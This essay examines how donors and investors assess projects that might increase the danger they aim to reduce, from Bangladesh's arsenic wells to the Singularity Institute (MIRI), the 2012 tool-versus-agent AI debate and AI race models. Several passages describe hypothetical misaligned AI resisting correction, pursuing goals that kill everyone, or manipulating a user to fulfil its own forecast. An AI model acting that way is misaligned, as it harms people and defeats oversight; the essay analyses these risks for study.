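# How funders assess organisations whose projects could worsen the danger they aim to reduce

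## When a failed project does harm instead of merely wasting money

Donors, foundations, public agencies and some investors pay other organisations to reduce dangers such as disease, war or industrial accidents. Most of this work does little harm if it fails. If a charity buys schoolbooks and nobody reads them, the donors lose their money and the pupils are about as well off as before. Other projects can injure people when they fail, sometimes in the way they were meant to prevent. The clearest current case is the attempt to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Its backers hope to prevent a catastrophe from AI, but a failed attempt could cause one.

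### The tube wells of Bangladesh

The problem is older than AI. In the 1970s many families in Bangladesh drank from ponds, and bacteria in the stagnant water gave infants and children gut infections that killed many of them. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, and the country's Department of Public Health Engineering installed tube wells, which are pipes 5 centimetres across, usually less than 200 metres deep, with a hand pump on top. The groundwater under much of the country naturally contained arsenic, which went unnoticed because standard water tests at the time did not cover it, as Smith, Lingas and Rahman explain in *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*, published by the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2000.

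Smith and his co-authors call the result the largest mass poisoning of a population in history. They estimate that 35 to 77 million of the country's 125 million people were at risk of drinking contaminated water. The upper figure is the whole population of the affected districts, so it overstates the number who drank arsenic. In 1998 the British Geological Survey tested 2,022 water samples, found 35% of them above the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre, and estimated that about 21 million people were drinking such water. A fuller survey in 2001 raised that estimate to 35 million, with 57 million drinking water above the WHO's stricter limit of 10 micrograms, according to *Columbia Program Digs Deeper into Arsenic Dilemma*. Skin lesions typically appear about ten years after a person starts drinking the water, and cancers after more than twenty. At 500 micrograms per litre, ten times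 the national limit, perhaps one drinker in ten eventually dies of a cancer caused by the arsenic.

In 1997 UNICEF reported that it had already passed its 2000 goal of giving 80% of Bangladesh's population access to "safe" water, although scientists had confirmed arsenic in the country's wells four years earlier. Progress was measured by the number of wells and taps, so the programme could look like a success while the poisoning went on. UNICEF had also lost the power to stop it, because a technology that a funder has helped to spread can remain in use without the funder's money. UNICEF cut back its support during the 1980s because private firms were installing wells by the million, and by 2000 three-quarters of the wells were privately owned.

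Even the benefit of the wells is hard to establish. Infant deaths from diarrhoea fell from as many as 36 per 1,000 live births in the 1970s to 13 per 1,000. *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* reports that later analysis does not support the common claim that the wells caused this fall, since over the same years oral rehydration salts came into wide use and sanitation, hygiene and nutrition improved. *Impact of tubewell access and tubewell depth on childhood diarrhea in Matlab* also treats the wells' share of the decline as unclear. To measure that share, one would need to know how many children would have died without the wells. This is the counterfactual, and every judgement about what a grant achieved depends on some guess about it. In the 1970s the benefit must have looked obvious and nobody thought of the harm, but thirty years later researchers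 could measure the harm much better than the benefit.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. The people who paid for the wells had no reason to suspect them, whereas an organisation that wants to build a safe superintelligence usually gives the danger of superintelligence as its reason for existing, so its funders know about the danger in advance. Arsenic poisoning was also partly reversible, because the body excretes arsenic quickly, early cases need no special treatment, and a household can change wells. Those who fear superintelligence think a serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

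### Why people who fear superintelligence try to build it

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most fear about superintelligence is that alignment will fail, since a system that outthinks people and pursues something else might also resist correction. Many people who share this fear have nonetheless worked to build such systems. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Igor Babuschkin of xAI all helped found frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI systems, and all three signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk.

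The oldest argument for both building AI and trying to make it safe is that, if somebody is going to build superintelligence whatever the cautious do, it matters a great deal whether the first one is aligned. The Singularity Institute, a small American charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, held this view. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, recorded in notes of an interview with the institute's staff that their mission was to see "friendly" AI built before the unfriendly sort (Karnofsky, 2011). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that in its early years the institute started a programming language, Flare, to help create a superhuman AI. It later dropped the language as the wrong problem to work on.

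In the same interview, Karnofsky suggested that the institute prove its competence by publishing or selling useful inventions. The staff were wary because sharing knowledge that helps anyone build general AI could help the wrong people and so work against the institute's mission. Karnofsky disagreed. He thought a group with rare insight should be able to sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would earn money and test its abilities. They did not resolve the disagreement, but if the staff were right, donors to the institute were funding knowledge that could do harm if it spread.

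A later argument rests on influence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave money to OpenAI, then a non-profit working mostly on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) argues that if AI were to transform society within twenty years or so, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. On this view, a funder backs a builder to influence what it builds. This is a weaker claim than the argument from getting there first, since it doesn't require OpenAI to be first, though it does require the funder's influence to make a difference.

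### Net-negative projects and expected value

A project is net-negative if it leaves the world worse off than if nobody had funded it. People raised this possibility about AI charities early on. In GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky said that he did not find the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. A reader named Paul Crowley asked in the comments how any ordinary charity could compete with one that achieved even a small cut in existential risk, the risk of humanity's destruction. Ian Turner replied that this held only if the charity's work was effective, and raised the possibility that its attempt to reduce the risk could instead bring about the end of life. Crowley answered that a donor need not be confident of success, as long as the expected reduction in risk was more than negligible.

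Crowley was using "expected" in its technical sense. A project's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 60% chance of doing the world 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 200 units of damage. Its expected value is 60 minus 80, or −20. The project is more likely to succeed than fail, but funding it is still a mistake if the alternative is that nobody builds anything.

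The result can change if a careless rival would otherwise build the same thing with only a 40% chance of success, which has an expected value of 40 minus 120, or −80. If the careful project replaces the rival's, the funder has improved matters by 60 units, even though the project it backed has a negative expected value, but if the rival builds anyway, the world faces both risks and the funding has made things worse. The careful project is the same in both cases, so the argument for getting there first depends on a claim about what other builders will do, which a funder can find harder to judge than the project itself.

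So Crowley's rule was right, but Turner had identified why it is difficult to apply: the donor may not know whether the expected change is up or down. A third commenter in the thread accepted Crowley's arithmetic but still thought donors had to take special care to check that an organisation was doing good at all.

That care can extend to everyday security. *SIAI An Examination*, a private donor's review of the institute's tax filings, noted a theft of $118,803 in 2009. One reader pointed out that stealing code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account, and told donors to make sure that their contributions did not increase the risk. He wanted security as strict as that of laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Another replied that the institute kept its AI work apart from its other activities, and that people more often accused its lead researcher of being too secretive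 about that work than of not being secretive enough.

### Who the funders are and what they stand to lose

From here on, "funder" means anyone who gives or invests money partly to reduce a danger.

An individual donor or a foundation gets no financial return, so the donor's only reason to give is a belief about what the project will do for other people. The lack of a financial return removes one source of bias but leaves others, such as the wish to be close to important work. A single donor can also provide a large share of a small organisation's income. The Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

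Donors who think carefully about impact often favour long shots, and Open Philanthropy described itself as willing to put in a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. This is sensible for most philanthropy, where the worst grant achieves nothing and one great success can make up for many failures. The reasoning no longer works when a grant could do great harm, because a single failure can then outweigh the successes. Open Philanthropy's published case for the OpenAI grant describes the hoped-for benefits at length without weighing the chance that the money would add to the danger, although the foundation did say that explaining its full thinking would be prohibitively difficult.

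Public agencies don't profit either. They must account for the money that governments or the public entrust to them, often by reporting against numerical targets. These targets can leave things out, as UNICEF's count of safe water points shows.

Investors stand to gain if a project succeeds. In the invented example above, an investor who puts in $10 million, and receives $40 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, would get back $24 million on average. The investment can therefore be a good one even when the project is bad for the world, because the 200 units of damage don't reduce the investor's return. An investor who sincerely wants to reduce risk must be willing to turn down some profitable deals, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish that investor from one who only wants profit. Investors may also want results sooner than is safe. Globes' *SSI could be set to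 unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports an estimate that some backers of Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, were pressing him to show progress towards a product.

When a project does harm, an investor can normally lose no more than the investment and a donor no more than the gift, while the people injured bear the rest. A catastrophe from superintelligence would presumably harm the funders too, so they have a personal reason to avoid it that UNICEF's donors abroad did not have with Bangladeshi well water. But each funder would be deciding on behalf of billions of people while bearing only one person's share of the harm.

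### From half a million dollars to seven billion

The sums involved have grown enormously. The Singularity Institute took in $631,794 in 2009. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a compilation of its tax filings, shows that it spent $644,669 in 2010. In 2011 its staff guessed that an attempt to build friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in 2017. By August 2026, according to Globes, SSI had raised about $7 billion in two years, some $5 billion of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia would probably earn the money back by selling its processors. SSI's average of about $3.5 billion a year is more than five thousand times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010.

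Individual donors have lost influence as the sums raised have grown. In 2010, one or two donors could have kept the Singularity Institute running or, by withholding their money, all but closed it. A $30 million gift to Safe Superintelligence (SSI) today would add less than 0.5 per cent to what it has raised, and a refusal would have almost no effect.

A funder who receives a request of this kind has a series of questions to answer:

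1. Do these people have the ability and the plan to do what they propose? GiveWell put this to the Singularity Institute in 2012, along with the question of whether its work might make matters worse.
2. By what routes could the money add to the danger, even if the organisation is honest and competent?
3. How should one weigh a chance of enormous benefit against a chance of enormous harm when nobody can measure either?
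4. If other funders have looked at the same project and declined, is one's own enthusiasm a reason to go ahead or a warning?
5. How can a funder judge technical work that it can't check, particularly when the organisation publishes little?
6. Do AI developers keep the safety promises they make while raising money?
7. Can a board seat, a contract or some other condition still change what an organisation does once it has the money?
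8. After all that, what can a funder conclude with any confidence, and should it give, refuse, or give only on certain terms?

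## GiveWell's 2012 assessment of the Singularity Institute

When Karnofsky first wrote about the Singularity Institute in 2010, he told GiveWell's readers that he knew it only from two blogs and from talking to its president, Michael Vassar. By 2012 he had read most of what its people had written and had argued at length with its supporters. That May, he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. Some of his reasons were ordinary, such as poor management, but he also expected that if the institute's work affected the risk of human extinction at all, it would raise that risk.

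GiveWell had until then kept to fields such as international aid, but a new project called GiveWell Labs allowed it to consider any charity. GiveWell as an organisation supported the refusal, but the arguments were Karnofsky's own. He published them on Less Wrong, a web forum popular with the institute's supporters, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied in about 14,000 words. Muehlhauser had seen a draft of Karnofsky's post, and he accepted from the start that the complaints were generally either correct or ones that the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

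### A "Friendly" AI that nobody has tested

As Karnofsky understood it, the institute thought that someone might build a superintelligence within 20 to 100 years. Such a system would have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world, and would act to get the highest score it could. People would be unable to stop it, so the outcome would depend on whether the rule matched what people want. The institute called a system with a matching rule "Friendly" and expected any other kind to wipe out humanity or do something worse. It therefore wanted to work out a theory of Friendliness in advance, for its own use or for whoever built the first superintelligence.

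Karnofsky granted the institute nearly all of this and still expected a disaster. He imagined that it built the machine and wrote a seemingly airtight argument that the goal was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the argument before the institute switched the machine on. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be about as bad as one from an unfriendly AI.

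He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He relied on a comparison with cryptography by Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought that the comparison understated the danger. Programmers might correctly write down values that are catastrophic, or the machine might have a false picture of the world that shows up only after it has changed a great deal. His view rested on a general belief that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and adjust them.

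Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) agreed that the task was very hard. He wrote that most goals that look plausible at first glance would lead an AI to kill everyone, even with a sound proof that it would keep those goals. But he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that careful people would miss something nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky thought human wishes were complicated but not infinitely so, and he would have been fairly relaxed about the task if he had two hundred years and no penalty for a wrong guess. That last condition weakens his argument considerably, since the fear is that a wrong guess would be final. He had the stronger argument about the nine-in-ten figure, because Karnofsky had supported it with only an intuition and an analogy.

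Even if the 90% figure were correct, it would not show that the institute was doing harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence built without any theory of Friendliness would end in disaster 99 times in 100, and one built with the theory 90 times in 100. The theory would then be worth having. Karnofsky acknowledged this, writing that he had so far shown only that the theory could bring a limited reduction in risk. To show harm, he needed to show that there was a safer way to build AI and that the institute was drawing people away from it.

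### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought he had found one in ordinary software. Google Maps considers many routes, scores them and displays the best, but it doesn't drive the car. He called a program of this kind a tool and distinguished it from an agent. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can leave out that last step as long as they can separate it from the calculation.

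Karnofsky argued that a superintelligent tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. People could examine its reasoning without fear of being misled, and could use it to test goals experimentally before giving any system the power to act. Its advice might make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. Yet he thought the institute assumed in its writings that a superintelligence would be an agent.

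Karnofsky had first worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and supported the institute. In the transcript and emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn objected that a tool would not remain just a tool, because anybody could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried out each answer. His example was a program that queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends that data. He also expected rival groups to feel strong pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

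Karnofsky conceded that adding such a loop would probably be easy, and he called the tool itself enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. But he could not see why an owner would let it act on its own. He argued that a greedy owner would ask it for weapons and keep control of it, and would not trust Friendliness research anyway, while a well-meaning owner who let others check his actions would be safe without that research.

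Yudkowsky denied that tools were as safe as they sounded. He argued that someone would have to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a program. A general planner can't examine every possible action, so it needs shortcuts, and these influence which plans it finds. It also has to explain its proposals. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check the claim. The designers might then reward it for forecasts that people understand and that come true, but this creates other problems. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which makes the forecast true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

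Karnofsky then proposed a concrete case based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would compute the plan that AIXI would follow, print it in readable form and answer people's questions about its effects, but would include no code to carry it out. People would adjust the goal until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory inputs, by combining a vast number of programs that may represent the world in ways no person would recognise, so it contains no readable account of the outside world to print. He added that the program would have to identify which of a plan's effects people care about. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might work by overwriting everyone's music, and the program would have to report that.

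Karnofsky replied that software developers had dealt with such difficulties many times by building an interface, running the program and improving it. Yudkowsky thought the record of simple programs was a poor guide. He argued that it would be hard to find out why even the winning entry in Netflix's contest for predicting which films people would like, which blended 107 algorithms, recommended a film. Karnofsky asked for examples of software that developers could not have made safe by trial and error and had to prove safe beforehand. A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code.

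By 2016 Karnofsky had lost much of his confidence in the distinction. He gives two reasons in his personal statement for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He had not seen any AI researcher use the tool argument against people who worried about AI, which was odd if the argument was as strong as he had believed. He had also learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. These methods might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and they made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its results. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

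Developers have since built both. The first widely used chatbots answered questions and left the user to act, much as Karnofsky had pictured. The same companies then connected their models to web browsers and other software, trained them on longer tasks, and began selling them as agents. In a typical agent, a program very nearly the same as Tallinn's master program repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and returns the result to the model.

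Karnofsky was right that a program could be highly capable without acting in the world, and that people could keep the acting step separate, but he was wrong to expect that they would want to. Customers pay for finished work, and a person who has to approve every step slows it down. Yudkowsky's argument in 2012 was a better guide to what companies would do than Karnofsky's example of Google Maps. Yudkowsky pointed out that a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's permission, and that most software acts unprompted because consulting a person takes too much effort or adds too little.

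The agents don't fit the institute's expectations very well either. Developers train them, watch how they behave and train them again, rather than writing a utility function that a mathematician could prove theorems about. This is closer to Karnofsky's "standard approach" to software than to finishing a theory in advance. Today's models have also learned from text much of the everyday knowledge that Yudkowsky expected to be so hard to specify, such as that people mind losing their music. But this knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will act on what people value, and his warning that nobody would be able to tell a system's reasons from its inner workings has largely held.

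### A story with many parts

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required many things to be true at once. Such scenarios are less likely than they seem. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a scenario requires five independent things to be true and each is 70% likely, the chance that all five are true is about 17%.

One of the steps was a sudden jump to superintelligence. Karnofsky thought it more likely that specialised programs would keep improving and change the world, or people's understanding of AI, so much that any theory written beforehand became useless. He told Tallinn that writing one early was like designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. He also thought Friendliness might not need a separate theory. Programmers judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by how helpful it was, and in such cases making a program more intelligent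 and making it do what people want are the same job. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Tallinn partly answered this in 2011. He put the probability that an AI disaster would kill everyone at 10% or more, and compared himself to a man with a terminal illness who has no reason to wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. He also compared the task to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who took part in the call and later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for that comparison to apply. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they imagined, and the steps they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Urgency is a reason to act only if the action is more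 likely to help than to hurt, so Tallinn's argument doesn't help a funder who can't tell which actions reduce the danger.

Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misread the plan. He said the institute wanted a team of experts who could work out which research would matter as AI developed, and did not mean to develop one theory regardless of events. Such people would be needed, he argued, even if AI did not advance in a sudden jump. Karnofsky accepted that his objections were weaker against this broader mission, but said that it required a more impressive organisation. A group that intends to do whatever proves necessary can't promise specific results for donors to check, as a group with a narrow task can, so donors have to trust its people.

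Karnofsky was right to doubt that a theory developed so early would fit later AI systems, since today's systems draw little on the mathematics the institute was working on in 2012. But the distinction he expected to look irrelevant is now a central concern of the field, known as alignment, and frontier developers employ teams to work on it.

### The step from "useless" to "harmful"

Karnofsky's claim that the institute would raise the risk rests on his first two objections. He argued that an agent is very likely to end in disaster, however carefully its designers choose its goal, while a tool is much safer and is what people build by default. The institute hoped to build an agent, and its theory would help and encourage others to build one. Any influence it had would therefore shift development from tools to agents. Karnofsky added that he thought the work was far more likely to have no effect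 either way. A donor who believed him would expect a donation to be wasted in all probability, and to do harm if it had any effect.

Karnofsky's argument is weakest on what other people would have built without the institute. If they were going to build agents anyway, a theory that made agents even slightly safer would reduce the risk. He considered this case and argued that a programmer who unleashed a superintelligent agent to win a race for power would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would be unlikely to apply a theory that slowed the project down. He saw security as the way to stop such people from launching an agent at all.

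That argument for expecting harm has lost most of its support. It assumed that sensible people would build only tools, leaving agents to reckless lone programmers. Companies now sell agents openly and also pay researchers to make them safer, so work on agent safety has many potential users. This does not show that the institute's work made anyone safer. Karnofsky's forecast that the work would have no effect is also hard to maintain, given how far the institute's ideas have spread. Whether their spread has helped or hurt is a separate question from the one he asked about tools.

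### Judging the people

GiveWell normally recommended charities that repeated something known to work. The institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky gave heavy weight to the quality of its people. He also warned that donors expect too much of new groups because they tend to remember effective organisations and forget ineffective ones.

One of Karnofsky's complaints was that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported it, but from hearing them speak he judged that neither shared its views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on transparency and strong institutions for safety. Karnofsky assumed from the lack of endorsements that people with the right expertise must know of some strong argument against the institute and weren't bothering to state it. Muehlhauser answered that the institute had not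 tried very hard to win endorsements.

He later decided that this was wrong. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the institute's questions but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then published *Superintelligence* (2014), which made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms that Karnofsky read didn't persuade him. He concluded that no academic field was the obvious source of expertise on the subject (Karnofsky, 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*), so the experts' silence had been almost no evidence of whether the institute was right.

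The same episode supports another of Karnofsky's complaints, that the institute argued badly in public. He had never found a clear response to his three objections in its enormous body of writing. People listened to Bostrom, whose message was very similar by Karnofsky's account, but who put it more clearly and carefully.

Karnofsky also said that the institute avoided testing itself. It had no clear targets, and it had not tried to win recognition with harmless inventions, which he had urged it to do in 2011. Tallinn had compared that advice to requiring that a cure for a fatal disease have a second use, and Muehlhauser said that commercial products would mostly distract the staff from their mission. By 2016 Karnofsky had softened on this point too, because he had read more about the history of philanthropy and found many cases where people seemed to have done great good through reasoning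 alone, without feedback along the way. Those cases bear on whether an untested project can succeed, but they don't address his other worry of 2012, which matters more for a funder of dangerous work, that such a project might go badly wrong without anyone noticing in time.

Karnofsky was also bothered by the institute's apparent belief that its members were unusually rational. He argued that the best evidence of this would be outstanding success at something, and he saw none. Muehlhauser replied that rationality predicts success only weakly, but he admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. Karnofsky also complained that the staff spent most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books, which had little to do with AI. Muehlhauser said that a proper research team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of talented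 mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a following before it could have either. The plan was reasonable, but it meant donors would pay for years of publicity before they saw any of the research they cared about.

The theft of $118,803 equalled 22% of the institute's 2009 budget, and Karnofsky saw it as a major failure of hiring or of financial controls. Muehlhauser did not dispute this in a comment under Karnofsky's post. He wrote that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. Before September 2011, the institute had no strategic plan and no working donor database, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. He said that three or four people now checked the bank accounts regularly, and that courts had issued judgments to recover much of the stolen money. A colleague credited the improvements to better funding,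 but Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that many of them came straight from a beginner's handbook on running charities.

These organisational complaints were the best founded, and judging them required no view about superintelligence. They are also relevant to the larger danger, because a group that fails to notice the loss of a fifth of its budget should not be trusted with a project in which one unnoticed mistake could be fatal.

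### Holding the money back

Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument, which the institute's own leaders did not use. He also rejected the claim that donors had to support the institute because nobody else was working on the problem. Donors who cared about extinction could instead put money in a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity that pays out later on the donor's recommendation) and announce that it was for reducing existential risk. The money would then be available to an organisation that deserved it.

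He thought this would serve the institute's mission better than a donation, even for people who did not accept that its work was dangerous, because it would give the staff a reason to improve. He didn't want the institute to lose all its funding, but he found the case for some funding stronger than the case for as much as it had.

Muehlhauser objected that the institute was already improving and needed money to continue, and that reforming it would be easier than starting again. He also noted that the charity that runs a donor-advised fund may legally overrule the donor. Karnofsky doubted that large providers such as Fidelity or Vanguard would do so, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it. Wei Dai asked what an organisation good enough to receive the money would look like, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if donors waited.

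Both sides found some support in later events. By 2015 the field had grown, and a donor who had waited could have joined the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy in funding research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Such a donor would have lost little by waiting three years and would have had more choice. But the Singularity Institute had also improved over the same period, using money from donors who had not waited. Its own executive director pressed hardest for reform and had begun before Karnofsky's post appeared, so it is difficult to say how much the threat of losing donations contributed.

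### What became of the institute

The institute, by now called MIRI, became more of a research group for a time. According to notes of an October 2013 meeting from Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI, while colleagues organised technical workshops. In a 2016 statement, Karnofsky credited MIRI with better operations and a clearer focus. His opinion mattered for funding because he was a co-founder and later chief executive of Open Philanthropy. The foundation, which had grown out of GiveWell Labs, commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's research and then made grants to MIRI.

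In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because its leaders thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. The following year, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

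The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, once hoped to build a Friendly superintelligence but now campaigns to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Its leaders now hold a view close to Karnofsky's first objection, that even a careful attempt would probably end in disaster, though they don't share his earlier hope that building tools instead of agents could avoid the danger. His criticism that the institute was steering people towards dangerous agents no longer applies. Donors in 2012 could not have foreseen this change, and those who gave to help build a Friendly AI also funded the staff and reputation that MIRI now uses to argue against the attempt.

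## How money meant to reduce a danger can add to it

A grant or investment can add to a danger in several ways besides the one Karnofsky feared in 2012. Most of these can do harm even when the organisation is honest and its project goes as planned.

### Building the dangerous system

A frontier developer spends most of its money on researchers and computing power, and both make its AI systems more capable. If it then fails to align them, its funders will have helped to pay for the systems that cause the disaster.

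The danger from keeping a powerful system in use grows with every month. Training a stronger system carries a separate danger, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes both dangers in an economic model of competing AI developers. A company that sells nothing until it has a safe superintelligence avoids much of the danger of use but still takes the risk of training.

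Nobody has built a superintelligence, so we have no past failures from which to estimate the risk. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan uses this figure as the top of a range, also tries 25%, and calls his numbers illustrative. His model assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an eighteen-month period of rapid progress. If that is even roughly right, a developer could go fifteen months without an accident and its funders would still have learned very little about how the project will end.

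A funder can't rely much on an AI developer's clean record, and has to look at what the money will pay for. If the project will only train systems weaker than those other companies already run, it adds little to the danger it is meant to reduce. If the developer plans to train stronger ones, the funder can ask what test result would make the developer stop, and who would have the authority to stop it.

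### Speeding up rivals

A well-run project can still do harm by making its competitors hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this happens.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 causes a disaster 60% of the time.

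A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

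When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n when n teams are equally placed. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level equals µ divided by (e × n), where e is enmity. If µ is 2 and e is 1, two teams take full precautions, but five teams take only 40% of them, because each expects to lose and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

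Information generally makes things worse. The formulas give these chances of disaster for the same µ and enmity:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. If it is barely ahead, it takes almost none. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two, so the leader takes fewer precautions.

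Extra teams can, however, lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble in that situation and all five are unlikely to be weak. Where enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team's capability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues find that less enmity always reduces the risk, and they suggest merging teams and sharing discoveries to reduce it.

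A funder that pays for safety research and makes the results available to everybody may still add to the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models competing states that must decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states are not yet using the riskiest versions, work that makes those versions safer may achieve less than expected or even backfire, because the states respond by taking more risk.

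Suppose two rivals both use a slow system with a 5% chance of disaster, because the fast one has a 50% chance. Researchers then find a way to cut the fast system's risk to 20%. If that is low enough to persuade the rivals to switch, the discovery has raised the danger from 5% to 20%. If the discovery had cut the fast system's risk to 2%, switching would have lowered the danger. And if the rivals had been using the fast system all along, either discovery would have helped. A funder of safety research therefore needs to know which systems developers are already willing to deploy, and whether the research would lead them to switch to a riskier one.

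Stafford and his co-authors also find that the effect of a laggard catching up depends on its hostility and ability. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or has little ability, doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. A very hostile laggard close behind the leader cuts corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So money that helps a laggard catch up could reduce the danger in a bitter race and increase it in a milder one.

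*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) assumes that a player who races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one who keeps to a moratorium always avoids it. A selfish player would then have reason to stop if losing to a cautious rival left them less than 15% worse off than winning safely, because losing that way would be better than winning recklessly.

Gan's model comes closest to the present industry. He fits it so that three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A rule limiting research at all three would extend this to 69 months. At the higher risk figure, the rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If all three instead kept racing but raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would still be 53.6%. On these numbers,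 funding safety research inside a racing company does some good, but far less than getting all the companies to slow down would.

The size of that gap depends on inputs that Gan chose. Slowing down also helps only if researchers use the extra months to learn about safety. In a version of the model where the danger comes only from having the systems in use and safety knowledge doesn't grow, going slower increases the danger by lengthening the exposure.

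Gan argues that companies hurry because each bears only part of the harm it risks and each wants commercial leadership. The desire for leadership accounts for 65% of the extra risk when he starts from the 75% figure and 44% when he starts from 25%. These percentages are averages, since the split depends on which cause one removes first. This is awkward for funders who invest rather than give, because their returns would come from the same commercial leadership that companies are hurrying to win.

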